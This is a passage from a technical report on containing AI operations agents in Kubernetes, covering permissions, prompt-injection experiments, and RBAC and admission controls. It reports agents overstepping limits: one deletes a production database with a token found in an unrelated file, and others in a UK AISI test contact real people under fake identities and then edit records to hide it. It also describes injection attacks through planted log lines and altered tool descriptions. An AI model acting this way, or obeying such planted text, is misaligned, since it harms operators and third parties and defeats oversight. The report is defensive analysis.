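The tool server matters more than any of the ten agents. A README for version 0.1.1 (kagent, 2026) lists functions that create, patch and delete Kubernetes objects, run commands in pods, install and remove packages, and execute shell commands. The functions that write are enabled by default, though a switch can disable them. The server uses its own pod's credentials unless the installer supplies others.

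The August chart installs a newer tool server, version 0.2.1. The tool server's own chart has a setting that replaces cluster-admin, the built-in role that allows every action on every resource, with read access to core objects other than secrets. kagent's reference lists no value for this setting, so the tool server appears to run as cluster-admin by default. If it does, and the shell function is still there, any agent that can call the server has effective permission over the whole cluster, however small its own role is. Kubernetes advises even human administrators to avoid cluster-admin accounts unless they specifically need them.

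kagent does create a separate ServiceAccount for each agent by default, which makes it possible to give them different rights. An installer can override this with one default account, an option that the reference recommends for cloud identity. Every agent without an account of its own then shares the same cloud permissions. Moreover, according to kagent's *tools ecosystem*, agents that use the Python version of Google's Agent Development Kit can run shell commands without any configuration. A team that gives such an agent a single harmless tool has therefore also given it a shell.

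Other projects start with fewer permissions. HolmesGPT's chart grants get, list and watch across all namespaces, but no write access. mcp.directory, a third-party guide to tool servers, reports that Microsoft's server for its managed Kubernetes service is read-only unless the installer requests write or administrator access. The guide also describes a smaller server, mcp-k8s-go, as read-only by default, but it mentions a flag that disables writing, which suggests that writing is on by default.

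Turning off a tool server's write functions narrows $F_i$, but the server's account keeps its write access unless the team also narrows $K_i$ by giving the account a read-only role. If the account keeps that access, a flaw in the server or another program that uses the account can let the agent write again.

### How large the excess is

Measuring excess permission requires comparing what an account may do with what its tasks need, whereas default settings show only what software requests. RBAC Atlas, a community database, covers what accounts may do in ordinary Kubernetes software by rating the permissions in installation packages. Its entry for the Elastic Agent chart, which installs monitoring software rather than an AI agent, lists 68 permissions across three ServiceAccounts. It rates 57 of them low risk, 5 medium, 3 high and 3 critical, but rates all three accounts critical overall.

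One of the three accounts belongs to kube-state-metrics, a program that publishes metrics about the objects in a cluster. Its role lets it list secrets in every namespace. The program needs only the secrets' metadata, but RBAC has no permission for listing secrets without their contents. Some of the excess permission in real clusters comes from limits like this, and writing roles more carefully would not remove it.

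RBAC Atlas also reports that overly permissive rules are common among operators (controllers that manage a particular application), but it does not compare those rules with the permissions the operators actually use. The evidence for AI agents is weaker still, because the coding assistant with the broad GitHub token is a single worked example from outside Kubernetes. Estimates of agents' excess permissions in production clusters are therefore based mainly on the defaults.

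### What the agencies ask for

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May 2026. CISA wrote it with the US National Security Agency and the national cyber security centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The document gives general advice, illustrated with invented scenarios, and reports no tests of the measures it recommends.

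The agencies advise organisations to use agentic AI only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give it broad or unrestricted access. Restarting a payments service is hard to call low-risk, so a team that followed this advice strictly would limit its agent to diagnosis that doesn't involve sensitive data. The agencies expect access to grow, and they recommend deploying agents in phases, with continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or reduce an agent's access.

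The document defines "privilege compromise" unusually broadly, as any case in which an agent gains more access rights than its function requires. The cause can be a misconfiguration or an inherited role, so no attacker need be involved. This is close to excess permission, except that the agencies compare the agent's rights with its function rather than its current task. A repair agent may need patch rights in ten namespaces for its function but in only one for today's task.

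An appendix on prerequisites for adopting agents sets a stricter standard. Access should cover only the exact resources, operations and timeframes needed, and credentials should expire when the job is complete. If a sub-task needs extra rights, the organisation should revoke them as soon as the sub-task ends. For high-impact actions, the main text also calls for credentials issued only at the moment of use.

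The agencies also want each agent to have its own identity and keys, and an entry in a registry that the organisation regularly checks against the agents actually running. An agent or key missing from the registry should have no access. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges, and if one agent delegates authority to another, the grant should expire and be recorded. A default kagent installation partly meets the first request by giving agents separate ServiceAccounts, but a shared tool server undoes much of the benefit because all the agents' requests through it reach the cluster under one account.

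The agencies warn about systems that check permissions once, at start-up, and keep relying on the result. The Kubernetes API server avoids the simplest form of this fault because it authorizes every request. A tool server that caches its own decisions can still have the fault, and the role the API server consults may date from a pilot two years ago. RBAC also has no field for a time limit. A token may expire within the hour, but the binding behind it lasts until someone deletes it, so the next token carries the same rights.

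## Why agents take permitted actions outside their task

Excess permissions do no harm until an agent uses them. A conventional program may leave most of its excess permissions unused for years because its code never uses them. An agent chooses its next action based on the text in its context, so a stray sentence in a log, an obstacle during a task, or a missing record of what it has already done can lead it to use an excess permission.

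### A log line that contains an instruction

In prompt injection, an agent treats text in the material it reads as an instruction. In an example from Podala Narasimha, an attacker controls one program in "prod-payments" and makes it write an instruction to its own log for any agent reading the log to free capacity by scaling "checkout" to zero.

Later, an alert about "checkout" starts the operations agent, which fetches recent logs from the namespace, as it would for any alert. The model's context now contains the alert, hundreds of ordinary log lines, many of them errors, and the planted line, which sounds like operational advice. If the model follows that advice, it calls a tool to set the number of replicas to zero. RBAC allows the request, and unless an admission policy checks the replica count, Kubernetes deletes the pods and customers can no longer pay.

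The attacker got "checkout" changed by writing to a log, and any container can write to its own log. The agent made the change through its tool server, so the attacker didn't need permission to make it.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* gives this example as analysis and does not measure how often a model would follow the planted line. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) assumes a weaker attacker, an outsider with no credentials who can only send traffic to a company's public services. The model in that paper reads security logs, labels events, writes summaries and recommends responses, but cannot call tools. The attacker wants it to label an intrusion harmless or recommend doing nothing. The model has no execution gap because it executes nothing, but a human analyst who trusts its summary may contain the attack too late.

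### Experiments with manipulated telemetry

In the experiment closest to the log-line example, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues attacked agents that diagnose faults in running applications (*When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*). The attacker could use only the application's public interface. Applications usually record failed requests together with some of the text the sender supplied, so an attacker who caused many errors could both place text in the telemetry (logs, metrics and traces) and set off the alert that started the agent.

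The planted text stated a false cause for the errors and a matching false remedy, such as rolling a program back to an older version with a known security hole. It did not order the agent to do anything. The researchers call this "adversarial reward-hacking". An agent investigating an incident is looking for a cause and a remedy, and it can get both from the text with little effort.

The researchers tested three applications, two agent designs, two models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) and three harmful remedies (adding a malicious software source, downgrading a service and weakening a security setting). They ran each of the 36 combinations five times, for 180 trials. They report that the attack succeeded 90% of the time on average. The rate was 97% on a social-network application that runs on Kubernetes and 82% on a hotel-booking system, where the attacker's text could appear only in recorded web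 addresses and was garbled by their encoding. GPT-4o accepted the false remedy in 96% of trials and GPT-4.1 in 84%.

The researchers also replaced their text with ten standard injections on the combination that had been easiest to attack, and all ten failed. In 53.6% of those runs the agent identified the telemetry as malicious, and in most of the others it ignored the planted text. The two models apparently recognised text that tried to take over their task but often missed a wrong diagnosis. Commercial and academic injection detectors had the same weakness. A model that does well on a test made up of planted instructions can therefore still accept a planted explanation.

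A trial counted as a success if the agent proposed the attacker's remedy, as judged by a second model. The researchers checked 20 of the judgements by hand and found no errors. The 90% therefore measures how often agents proposed the remedy, not how often they carried it out. A fully automatic system would carry it out next. Pasquini and colleagues found a different danger in systems with human review. Agents often added true details to the false diagnosis, such as the exact version of the web server, which made it more convincing to a reviewer.

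They also tested a tool meant to remove the cause. It finds where outsiders' text can appear in an application's telemetry and replaces that text with neutral labels before the agent reads it. When they repeated the attacks with the tool in place, none succeeded. The tool is suited to defending against an attacker who can only send requests. It would probably not stop the attacker in the log-line example, who controls a whole program and can write log lines in any form.

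Filters that look for suspicious wording do less well unless someone adapts them. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) tested NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for filtering a model's inputs and outputs, on injections written for security operations. The default configuration caught 25.0% of them. A version adapted to the job caught 94.5% and wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless inputs, but the same team wrote both the adapted version and the test set.

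### How often injection works on 2026 models

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are old models, so the 90% figure is weak evidence of how an agent deployed today would behave. Newer models have been tested in other settings. By spring 2026, according to VentureBeat, Anthropic was publishing prompt-injection results for tool use, coding, computer use and web browsing, and OpenAI was publishing them for connectors to outside services. Google published none, and Meta relied on AgentDojo, a benchmark researchers commonly used in 2024 that pairs 97 ordinary agent tasks with planted instructions. None of these tests covers operating a cluster.

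In July 2026, Anthropic reported how often an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts against its own models and its competitors'. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the figures. In August, OpenAI published a different test, which gives average success rates for instructions hidden in content that an agent processes. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports the test.

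| Model | Anthropic's test, within 15 attempts | OpenAI's test, average success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | – |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | 2.94% |

The two tests rank OpenAI's three models in opposite orders. Luna was the easiest to attack in Anthropic's test and the hardest in OpenAI's, so a team choosing a model for its operations agent can't conclude much from a difference of a few percentage points on someone else's test. How the attack arrives makes a larger difference. OpenAI found that Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks made directly through chat, roughly one seventy-fifth of the rate for hidden instructions. An operations agent is exposed to hidden instructions because most of its work is reading logs, which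 can contain them.

The number of attempts also matters. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for a model from 2025 on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, the success rate would be 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic measured 3.1% for one attempt and 20.0% for fifteen, compared with the 38% that independence would predict. Repeated attempts therefore raise the success rate considerably, but less than independent attempts would, presumably because attacks almost never work on some targets and soon work on others. An attacker who controls a program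 can easily write a new log line every minute, so the rates for many attempts are the right ones to use for a cluster.

The measured rate also depends on what a test counts as a success. Gray Swan ran a three-week competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Attackers succeeded 8,648 times, about 3% of attempts, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attack counted only if the agent both performed the harmful action and concealed it from the user. If an agent had scaled "checkout" to zero and then told the user, the attack would have counted as a failure, so the results undercount the harmful actions that matter here.

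### Altered tool descriptions

A tool description usually enters the model's context at the start of every task, while a log line enters only if the agent reads that log. Whoever writes the description can therefore put text in the model's context in every session.

Podala Narasimha describes an attack through an outside company's MCP server that a team approved months earlier. The server's operator, or someone who has broken into it, adds an instruction to one tool's description to read a secret from the cluster's configuration and include it in an argument when calling the tool. During an ordinary task, the agent reads the tool descriptions and follows the instruction, which sends the secret out of the cluster. The agent already had permission to read the secret, and the team had approved the tool, which still has the same name.

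The team's approval did not prevent this because it applied only to the description at the time of the review. The protocol lets a server supply its own descriptions, so the text can change without anyone installing anything. Attackers can also publish a tool server under a name that resembles a well-known one, or give a tool the same name as one from another server, so that the model calls the wrong tool.

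*Containing the Autonomous Operator* notes that earlier work has demonstrated attacks on widely used client programs through instructions hidden in tool descriptions. The paper analyzes such attacks in clusters but does not measure them. They are harder to start than a log injection because the attacker needs control of a tool server, but once started they reach every agent that uses the server.

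A tool description can also mislead by accident. Suppose a maintainer shortens the description of a tool that moves a database to a larger disk, and drops the sentence explaining that it deletes the old disk first. The description is the model's only information about what the tool does. An agent that calls the tool to make room then deletes a disk nobody asked it to delete, even though every component worked as its author intended.

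### Overreach without an attacker

An agent can go beyond its task without any planted text. It may misread what the person wanted, or it may understand the task but meet an obstacle and use any available way around it. The most detailed account of the second case comes from a security test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), although it was not a test of agents in a Kubernetes cluster.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a security challenge in July 2026, with seven models. Each agent had to break into a simulated network and find, for example, a protected piece of data. AISI gave the agents open internet access to download tools and switched off the classifiers that developers normally use to block dangerous behaviour. In 10 of the runs (about 8%), agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations without AISI's approval.

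In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer for approval. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

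The agents contacted the maintainer without breaking out of their isolated environments. They used an internet connection that AISI had deliberately opened for downloads. In cluster terms, the connection was part of their effective permission, but contacting the maintainer was outside the task scope, and no control limited the connection to that scope.

AISI gives several reasons for the behaviour. The agents kept searching for a way to complete a difficult task. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the permitted scope, although agents also exceeded their scope in runs with correct instructions. Nobody had told them to leave real people alone, because such instructions had not seemed necessary before. Similarly, Qu and colleagues found that their coding agents went out of scope far more often when the prompt did not state the scope.

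An operations team cannot apply the 8% rate to its own agents. Asking an agent to break into a network invites hostile behaviour more than asking it to "fix checkout" does, and a commercial model, unlike the models tested, would have its classifiers switched on. AISI also cannot say when, or whether, the agents' behaviour reflected an understanding that the targets were real. The rate also varied widely between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for 2 actions in 1 of its 35 runs (3%), and the other five models for none in 44 runs.

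The runs also affected one another. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing the accounts it had created, and agents in other runs found and used them. One run that goes wrong can therefore make the next more likely to go wrong, and this risk applies to a cluster where several agents read the same tickets and logs.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

A case from April 2026 shows overreach in ordinary commercial use. PocketOS makes software for car-rental firms and kept its database with the hosting company Railway. Its founder, Crane, gives the customer's account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, and Abdelwahab describes the case on Railway's blog in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

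A coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy used for testing, when it found credentials that did not match. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the disk space that holds a database, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It found a token for Railway's API in a file unrelated to the task and used it to delete the volume with a single request. The volume held the production database. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds and also removed the volume's backups.

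Crane had created the token to add and remove internet domain names, but it also allowed the deletion because it could delete any volume in the account. He writes that Railway's tokens could not be restricted. Abdelwahab disagrees, writing that Railway offered tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, but that the page for creating them did not make the choice obvious and the easiest way to create one produced the broadest token. A token limited to the staging environment would have saved the production database. But none of the three token types Abdelwahab lists restricts the kinds of operations it allows, so even the narrowest could apparently do more than manage domains.

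Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, while its API carried it out immediately. People mostly used the dashboard, and scripts used the API because the people who wrote them had already decided what they should do. The agent also used the API, but it had decided on the deletion only a moment before. Railway has since added the same delay to the API.

When asked for an explanation, the agent admitted that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane calls this a confession. It is weak evidence of the cause, because a model asked to explain a disaster will write a plausible explanation whether or not it describes what led to the request. The request and the token are better evidence, and both companies agree on them. Crane also reported that his latest recoverable backup was three months old. Abdelwahab says that Railway later recovered all the data from backups,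 and that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable.

The agent's written instructions did not prevent the deletion either. One rule forbade destructive commands in Git, the version-control system, unless the user asked for them. The rule did not mention volumes, so on a strict reading the deletion was within the written policy, though outside the task. The rule's author surely meant it to forbid such deletions too, but nothing enforced it. On either reading, the deletion is an example of the gap between what agents are permitted to do and what they do.

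In an unconfirmed report on Railway's support forum, *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a customer posting as johanstivenrengifo says they asked Railway's built-in agent to analyse a connection error. The customer writes that the agent deleted the database, set up a new one and deleted the disk with the data. Abdelwahab, however, writes that the built-in agent holds all destructive changes for the user to review. If the customer is right, the agent attempted a repair when asked for a diagnosis, which is how an operations agent is most likely to exceed its task.

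Both deletions went through Railway's platform, not a Kubernetes cluster, but the conditions would be easy to reproduce in a cluster. An agent that receives a 403 from the API server might find an administrator's credentials in a directory mounted into its pod, and the API server would accept them. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* reports two smaller failures from live tests of an agent that responds to security incidents. The agent named its targets imprecisely, and its intended action drifted from the one the incident called for. A control outside the model stopped both failures before any command ran.

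### Doing the same thing again

A restart is often a sensible first response to a failing service. Podala Narasimha describes an agent that restarts a Deployment when the real problem is a database elsewhere. The errors continue, so the agent restarts the Deployment again. Each time, the new pods have to reconnect to the already struggling database. The extra load makes the errors worse, which gives the agent stronger evidence that something is wrong.

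A person would probably stop after two or three restarts, but an agent may continue, especially if the loop runs through more than one session. Each new alert from the monitoring system starts a task with a fresh context, which doesn't include the earlier restarts unless the agent looks for them. Another restart is therefore a reasonable decision given what the agent sees in each session.

Podala Narasimha considers such loops the most likely harm in practice because they don't require an attacker. That seems plausible, but the paper includes no count of incidents, and ordinary automation can loop too, such as when a badly written script keeps restarting a service.

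Whether a repeated restart is outside the task depends on what the engineer asked for. If the engineer asked for one restart, a second is outside the task. If the engineer asked the agent to restore the service, a few restarts may be a normal way to do that, and only those beyond the number the engineer would have accepted are outside the task. To make this distinction, the log must record each restart as a separate action, even though the requests look alike.

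Kubernetes itself can also cause an agent to repeat an action. Fussell (2026), in *Kubernetes Gave AI Agents a Place to Run*, points out that Kubernetes replaces a failed pod on the assumption that any copy can take over. This suits a web server that keeps its data elsewhere, but an agent may be halfway through a task that has lasted for days. His example is an agent that handles customer refunds. It looks up the transaction, checks the refund policy and a fraud service, and then waits for the customer to reply. If the pod fails after the agent issues the refund but before anything records it, the replacement starts from the last saved state, in which the customer is still owed money, and pays the refund again.

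Newer runtimes do not remove the problem. Agent Substrate can save an idle agent's state and resume the agent in under 500 milliseconds, but the saved state does not include what happened after the save. Fussell argues that agents should run on software that records each completed step, but his article contains no measurements.

The harm depends on whether the action can safely happen twice. In mathematics, an operation $f$ is idempotent if doing it again changes nothing:

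$$f(f(x)) = f(x).$$

Many Kubernetes requests can be repeated without further effect because they describe a desired state. Setting "checkout" to five replicas twice leaves five replicas. But if the request adds two replicas to the current number, repeating it takes "checkout" from five to seven and then to nine. Repeating the usual restart replaces all the pods again, because each request writes a new time into the pod template. A recovered agent that repeats its last step may therefore do nothing or cause a second interruption, depending on how the tool server writes the request.

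### Steps that are acceptable one at a time

An agent may have permission to read customer records and send email, and each may be part of its normal work. If it reads the records and then emails them to a stranger, the harm comes from the order of the two actions, because an email sent before the agent had read the records could not have exposed them.

*This action is fine, except after that one* (2026), an IO+ interview with Maurits Kaptein of the security company Kyvvu, describes two incidents in which agents took permitted actions outside their task, though neither happened in a Kubernetes cluster. In the PipeLeak attack on Salesforce's Agentforce and the ShareLeak attack on Microsoft's Copilot Studio, planted instructions led agents to read confidential company data and email it out, using only calls they were authorized to make.

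The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent's combined ability to read private data, take in untrusted content and send messages out. An operations agent easily has all three abilities, because it reads configuration and logs written by other people's programs, and can comment on tickets or open changes in a shared repository. IO+ reports that about 98% of agents in production have this combination, but does not explain how the figure was measured.

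A sequence of reasonable actions can also do harm without an attacker. Draining a node moves its pods to other nodes so that someone can repair the machine, and an agent may reasonably drain any one node. If three nodes look faulty and it drains each in turn, the remaining nodes may not have room for all the pods. Deleting an old backup and changing the structure of a database are both routine, but an agent that deletes the backup right before the change removes the copy that someone might need to undo it.

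In the IO+ interview, Kaptein blames the accidents to date on harmful sequences of allowed steps. He sells a product that checks sequences, and the evidence for his claim is mixed. At PocketOS, a single request did all the damage. In PipeLeak and ShareLeak, prompt injection led the agents to attempt the theft, which the controls missed because it was a sequence of allowed steps. Blocking the injected text would have prevented both thefts, but it would not stop an agent that drains too many nodes on its own.

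### Would better models solve this?

Some of these failures look like poor judgment, and models' judgment is improving. Most of the attacks by Pasquini and colleagues would have failed against a model that noticed it was odd for an error log to contain repair instructions. GPT-4.1 did somewhat better than GPT-4o in their trials, and reported success rates for prompt injection have fallen a great deal since. Within ten attempts, 33.6% of attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 2.0% against Opus 5 within fifteen. The figures may come from different tests, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but the direction is clear. According to Schneier on Security, nobody can prevent prompt injection in the general case, but developers are getting much better at blocking particular cases.

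Improvement has been uneven, however. On Anthropic's test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0%, close to the 20.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.5. To benefit from better models, a team has to choose the right ones and replace them as attackers adapt.

A more serious difficulty is that resisting injection and staying within a task seem to be separate abilities. Mythos 5 was among the most resistant models in Anthropic's test, with an injection success rate of 2.6% within fifteen attempts, but it took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions in AISI's test. The two tests differ in almost every condition, and AISI had switched off the safety classifiers, so this single comparison is only suggestive. Still, there is reason to expect the two abilities to be separate, because a strong agent that meets an obstacle finds another route where a weak one would get stuck and report failure. Unless something in the agent's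 training or instructions rules that route out, greater skill gives it more ways to leave the task. AISI says it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier generations of models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models became more capable.

Developers are trying to train models to show more restraint, which may help, but no model can account for information missing from its context. A cautious model could ask before deleting a volume, or check whether a refund had already gone out before sending one. Yet even a perfect model will send the refund twice if the record of the first one vanished with the pod and no tool can look it up. It will also call a tool that deletes a volume if the tool's description doesn't mention the deletion.

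The remaining disagreement is largely about how rare harmful out-of-scope changes need to be. If an agent handles 200 alerts a day and makes such a change once in every 10,000, it will still make about seven a year. That rate is far lower than any of the tests above could establish. A company could tolerate seven a year if the agent can only restart a few services, but even one is too many if its token can delete the production database. A better model would only delay that one.

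## Limits enforced by the Kubernetes API server

Better models make harmful requests rarer, but a cluster can also refuse them whatever the model produces. Podala Narasimha builds a complete design on this idea. The design first requires every control to hold even if an attacker has taken over the agent completely and picks all its tools and arguments. A refusal by the API server meets this requirement as long as the agent has no permission to edit the server's rules, but an instruction in the agent's prompt does not, because the attacker can override it.

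This rule assumes the worst case, that the attacker can execute any action in the effective permission $P$, so the executed actions $E$ could include all of $P$. It then makes little difference whether an injection succeeds 2% or 20% of the time, and a control is useful only to the extent that it removes actions from $P$.

The design has seven layers:

| Layer | Main controls |
|---|---|
| Identity | Separate ServiceAccounts, short-lived tokens, delegated user authority |
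| Authorization and admission | Narrow RBAC roles, admission policies on the content of changes |
| Execution isolation | Sandboxes for code the agent writes |
| Network | No outgoing traffic except to listed destinations |
| Tool mediation | An agent gateway that checks each tool call and its arguments |
| Data and secrets | No credentials in the model's context, a separate agent for reading untrusted text |
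| Runtime detection and response | Monitoring of system calls and audit logs, a switch that disables an agent |

Human approval, budgets and limits on autonomy apply across all seven. The API server enforces the second layer and part of the first.

The preprint, dated October 2026, is a single-author analysis without measured attack rates or costs, and its table of which layers counter which threats is the author's own assessment. Podala Narasimha still claims that attacks beginning with injected text face two independent preventive controls, one in the gateway and one elsewhere in the system, so a single misconfiguration should not lead to harm. The planted log line that asks an agent to scale "checkout" to zero would have to get past three independent enforcement points. The preprint includes the main policies in full, so anyone can compare them with the Kubernetes documentation.

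### One identity per agent

Podala Narasimha gives each agent and each class of tool server its own ServiceAccount, and never uses a namespace's default account. A team can then give a diagnosis agent and a repair agent different roles, and can shut one down without the other. Pods that never call the API server, such as sandboxes, get no token, so a script running in one has no token to steal.

If a pod needs a token, the token should be short-lived and name its intended recipient, called the audience. For example, an agent might prove its identity to the gateway with a token whose audience is the gateway. If that token leaks into a log, a thief can't use it to change the cluster, because the API server rejects tokens meant for another recipient.

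An agent gets its cloud identity from a setting that links its ServiceAccount to a role at the cloud provider. Which team controls that setting may depend on the provider. The preprint recommends that the platform team own it. Otherwise, an agent with write access to its own namespace might widen its cloud permissions by editing an annotation on its ServiceAccount.

Software can set up identities like these automatically. In Red Hat's *Zero trust AI agents on Kubernetes* (2026), an engineer describes two weeks of running agents on Kagenti, an agent control plane that Red Hat is developing. Each agent's pod received a certificate that named its namespace and ServiceAccount. Helper programs renewed the certificate and registered the agent so that it could obtain short-lived tokens with limited scope, and nobody had to store an API key in the configuration. The engineer checked that a pod in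 an unauthorized namespace could not connect to an agent, but did not test what an agent could do with its tokens. The agent whose code appears in the post had no tools.

Separate identities for agents help only if the API server receives them, but a shared tool server sends every request under its own identity. A team can avoid this by running a separate tool server for each class of agent, or by having the shared server pass along the identity of whoever asked for the change.

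Whichever account sends the requests, each of its roles should cover a single namespace. Podala Narasimha rules out ClusterRoles with write verbs for agents and makes read-only access the default. Single-namespace roles take more upkeep, since an account that works in ten namespaces needs ten bindings, but the account can't access a new namespace until somebody adds a binding.

### When an action needs two permissions

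A narrow role still doesn't stop a user from getting the agent to do something that the user may not do. Delegated authority is meant to prevent this. If $U$ is what the user may do and $A$ is what the agent may do, then the agent, when acting for that user, may do only

$$U \cap A.$$

Suppose an engineer may get, patch and delete Deployments in "prod-payments" and "prod-cart", for 3 × 2 = 6 combinations of verb and namespace. The repair agent may get and patch Deployments in those two namespaces and in "prod-ledger", for 2 × 3 = 6 combinations.

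| | prod-payments | prod-cart | prod-ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | get, patch, delete | get, patch, delete | – |
| Agent | get, patch | get, patch | get, patch |
| Agent acting for the engineer | get, patch | get, patch | – |

Four combinations remain in the intersection of the agent's permissions and the engineer's. The agent can't change the ledger for this engineer, who has no rights there, and it can't delete anything because its own role doesn't allow it. If a developer with read access asks the same agent for a restart, the request fails because the intersection doesn't include patch permission.

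The intersection depends on who makes the request and stays the same whatever they ask for. If the engineer wants only "checkout" restarted, the two combinations in "prod-cart" are excess permission, and a planted log line could still lead the agent to restart "cart".

Delegation also needs a user, but a task triggered by an alert has none. Without a substitute for $U$, the agent acts with all of $A$, so tasks that no person started get the widest permissions. A team could avoid this by giving the alerting service an identity with few rights and using those rights as $U$.

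### Token exchange and impersonation

The request has to carry the user's authority. One method is token exchange, which is defined by an internet standard. The tool server receives a token that names both the user and the agent, and its own code is supposed to allow only what both may do. If the tool server then calls the API server with its own token, RBAC applies only the tool server's permissions, so a tool server that skips the check or gets it wrong can do anything its account allows.

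With impersonation, the tool server authenticates with its own token and names the user in a header. According to Kubernetes' *User Impersonation*, the API server confirms that the tool server may impersonate this user, replaces the tool server's identity with the user's, and then authorizes the request as that user. Impersonation can give a caller much more power than its own account has. In the documentation's example, RBAC doesn't allow a user named Clark to drain a node, so he repeats the command as "superman", in the group system:masters, and the command succeeds.

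Podala Narasimha recommends impersonation, with limits on which users an agent may impersonate, so that RBAC applies the user's permissions. That gives the agent all of the user's permissions, $U$, which can be much larger than $U \cap A$. In the example above, the agent could delete Deployments, which its own role does not allow. If the user is a cluster administrator, the agent has administrator permissions for the duration of the request. The older form of impersonation cannot limit this, because an account that may impersonate someone may do everything that person can do.

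Constrained impersonation, a newer form, adds such a limit. Its design document, Kubernetes' *KEP-5284* (2025), requires the impersonator to hold two permissions, one to impersonate a particular identity and one to use a particular verb on a particular resource while doing so. The impersonated user still needs permission for the action. A team could let the tool server impersonate the engineer only to get and patch Deployments in the three namespaces. The result is the same four combinations as in the table.

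The designers considered allowing only actions permitted to both the impersonator and the identity it impersonates, but rejected this because the impersonator would then need each permission itself. Under the design they chose, the tool server does not need permission to patch anything under its own name. The security gain is smaller than it may seem, because anyone who steals the tool server's token can also send the impersonation header.

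Permissions for different users also combine. Suppose the tool server should patch Deployments only for the engineer and create secrets only for an administrator. Kubernetes can't tie each action to one user, so the tool server may attempt either action for either person, and only that person's own role can stop it. Grants that cover different namespaces combine in the same way. A more immediate problem is that the API server falls back to the older impersonate permission if the constrained check fails, so adding the new permissions restricts nothing unless the team also deletes the old one.

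Kubernetes has enabled constrained impersonation by default, as a beta feature, since version 1.36. The design document gives version 1.38 as the target for a stable release. At least one Kubernetes project documents a use for it, though not for AI agents. *Secure Status Reporting* describes a program that reports whether a node is ready. Constrained impersonation lets the program alter only its own node's status, whereas an ordinary role would let it alter the status of every node in the cluster.

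### The rule against scaling to zero

A team needs an admission policy to allow a restart but forbid a shutdown. Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy* describes how to write rules as short expressions that the API server evaluates without calling another program. A policy defines which requests it covers and what must be true of them. It has no effect until a second object, the binding, sets where it applies and whether a failed check blocks the request, produces a warning or adds a note to the audit log.

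Podala Narasimha prints a policy of this kind for agents. In plain words, its clauses are:

- The policy covers requests to create, change or delete a Deployment or a StatefulSet (a similar object for programs that keep data), and requests to the scale endpoint of either.
- It applies only if the requester's username belongs to a ServiceAccount in the namespace "agents".
- It refuses changes in "agents" itself and in any namespace whose name begins with "kube-", a prefix that Kubernetes reserves for its own components.
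- It refuses deletions, with a message telling the agent to propose the change through Git.
- For every other change, the number of replicas must be above zero or absent.
- If the API server can't evaluate the policy, it refuses the request.

A patch normally counts as an update at this stage, so a patch that sets "checkout" to zero replicas falls under the fifth clause. Allowing a Deployment that omits the replica count is sensible because Kubernetes defaults to one replica. The preprint adds that the rule applies even if an agent bypasses the gateway and calls the API server with a stolen token.

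### Three faults

The first fault is that the username condition doesn't match the tool servers, which send the requests. In the preprint's architecture, the agents run in the "agents" namespace and the tool servers run in a separate one, so a tool server's username doesn't have the prefix for "agents". According to the Kubernetes documentation, the API server skips a policy if any of its match conditions is false. A tool server can therefore scale the "checkout" Deployment to zero replicas if its role lets it patch the Deployment.

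The preprint describes policies that match both agent and tool identities, so the printed rule is narrower than the design. This also weakens the claim about stolen tokens, because the tool servers hold the tokens worth stealing and the rule doesn't apply to someone who uses a stolen one.

Adding the tool servers to the match condition would not be enough if they use impersonation. According to the Kubernetes design document, admission then runs against the impersonated user, in this case the engineer, so a policy limited to the accounts of agents and tool servers skips the request. The preprint recommends both this policy, in its admission layer, and impersonation, in its identity layer, even though impersonating the engineer bypasses the policy.

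The third fault is less certain. A program can change the number of replicas by patching the Deployment or by sending a request to its scale endpoint, which takes a small object called Scale. According to an issue in Red Hat's OpenShift tracker, a scale request does not run the admission checks for the object being scaled, so a policy that lists only Deployments does not cover it. The preprint avoids this by also listing the scale endpoints.

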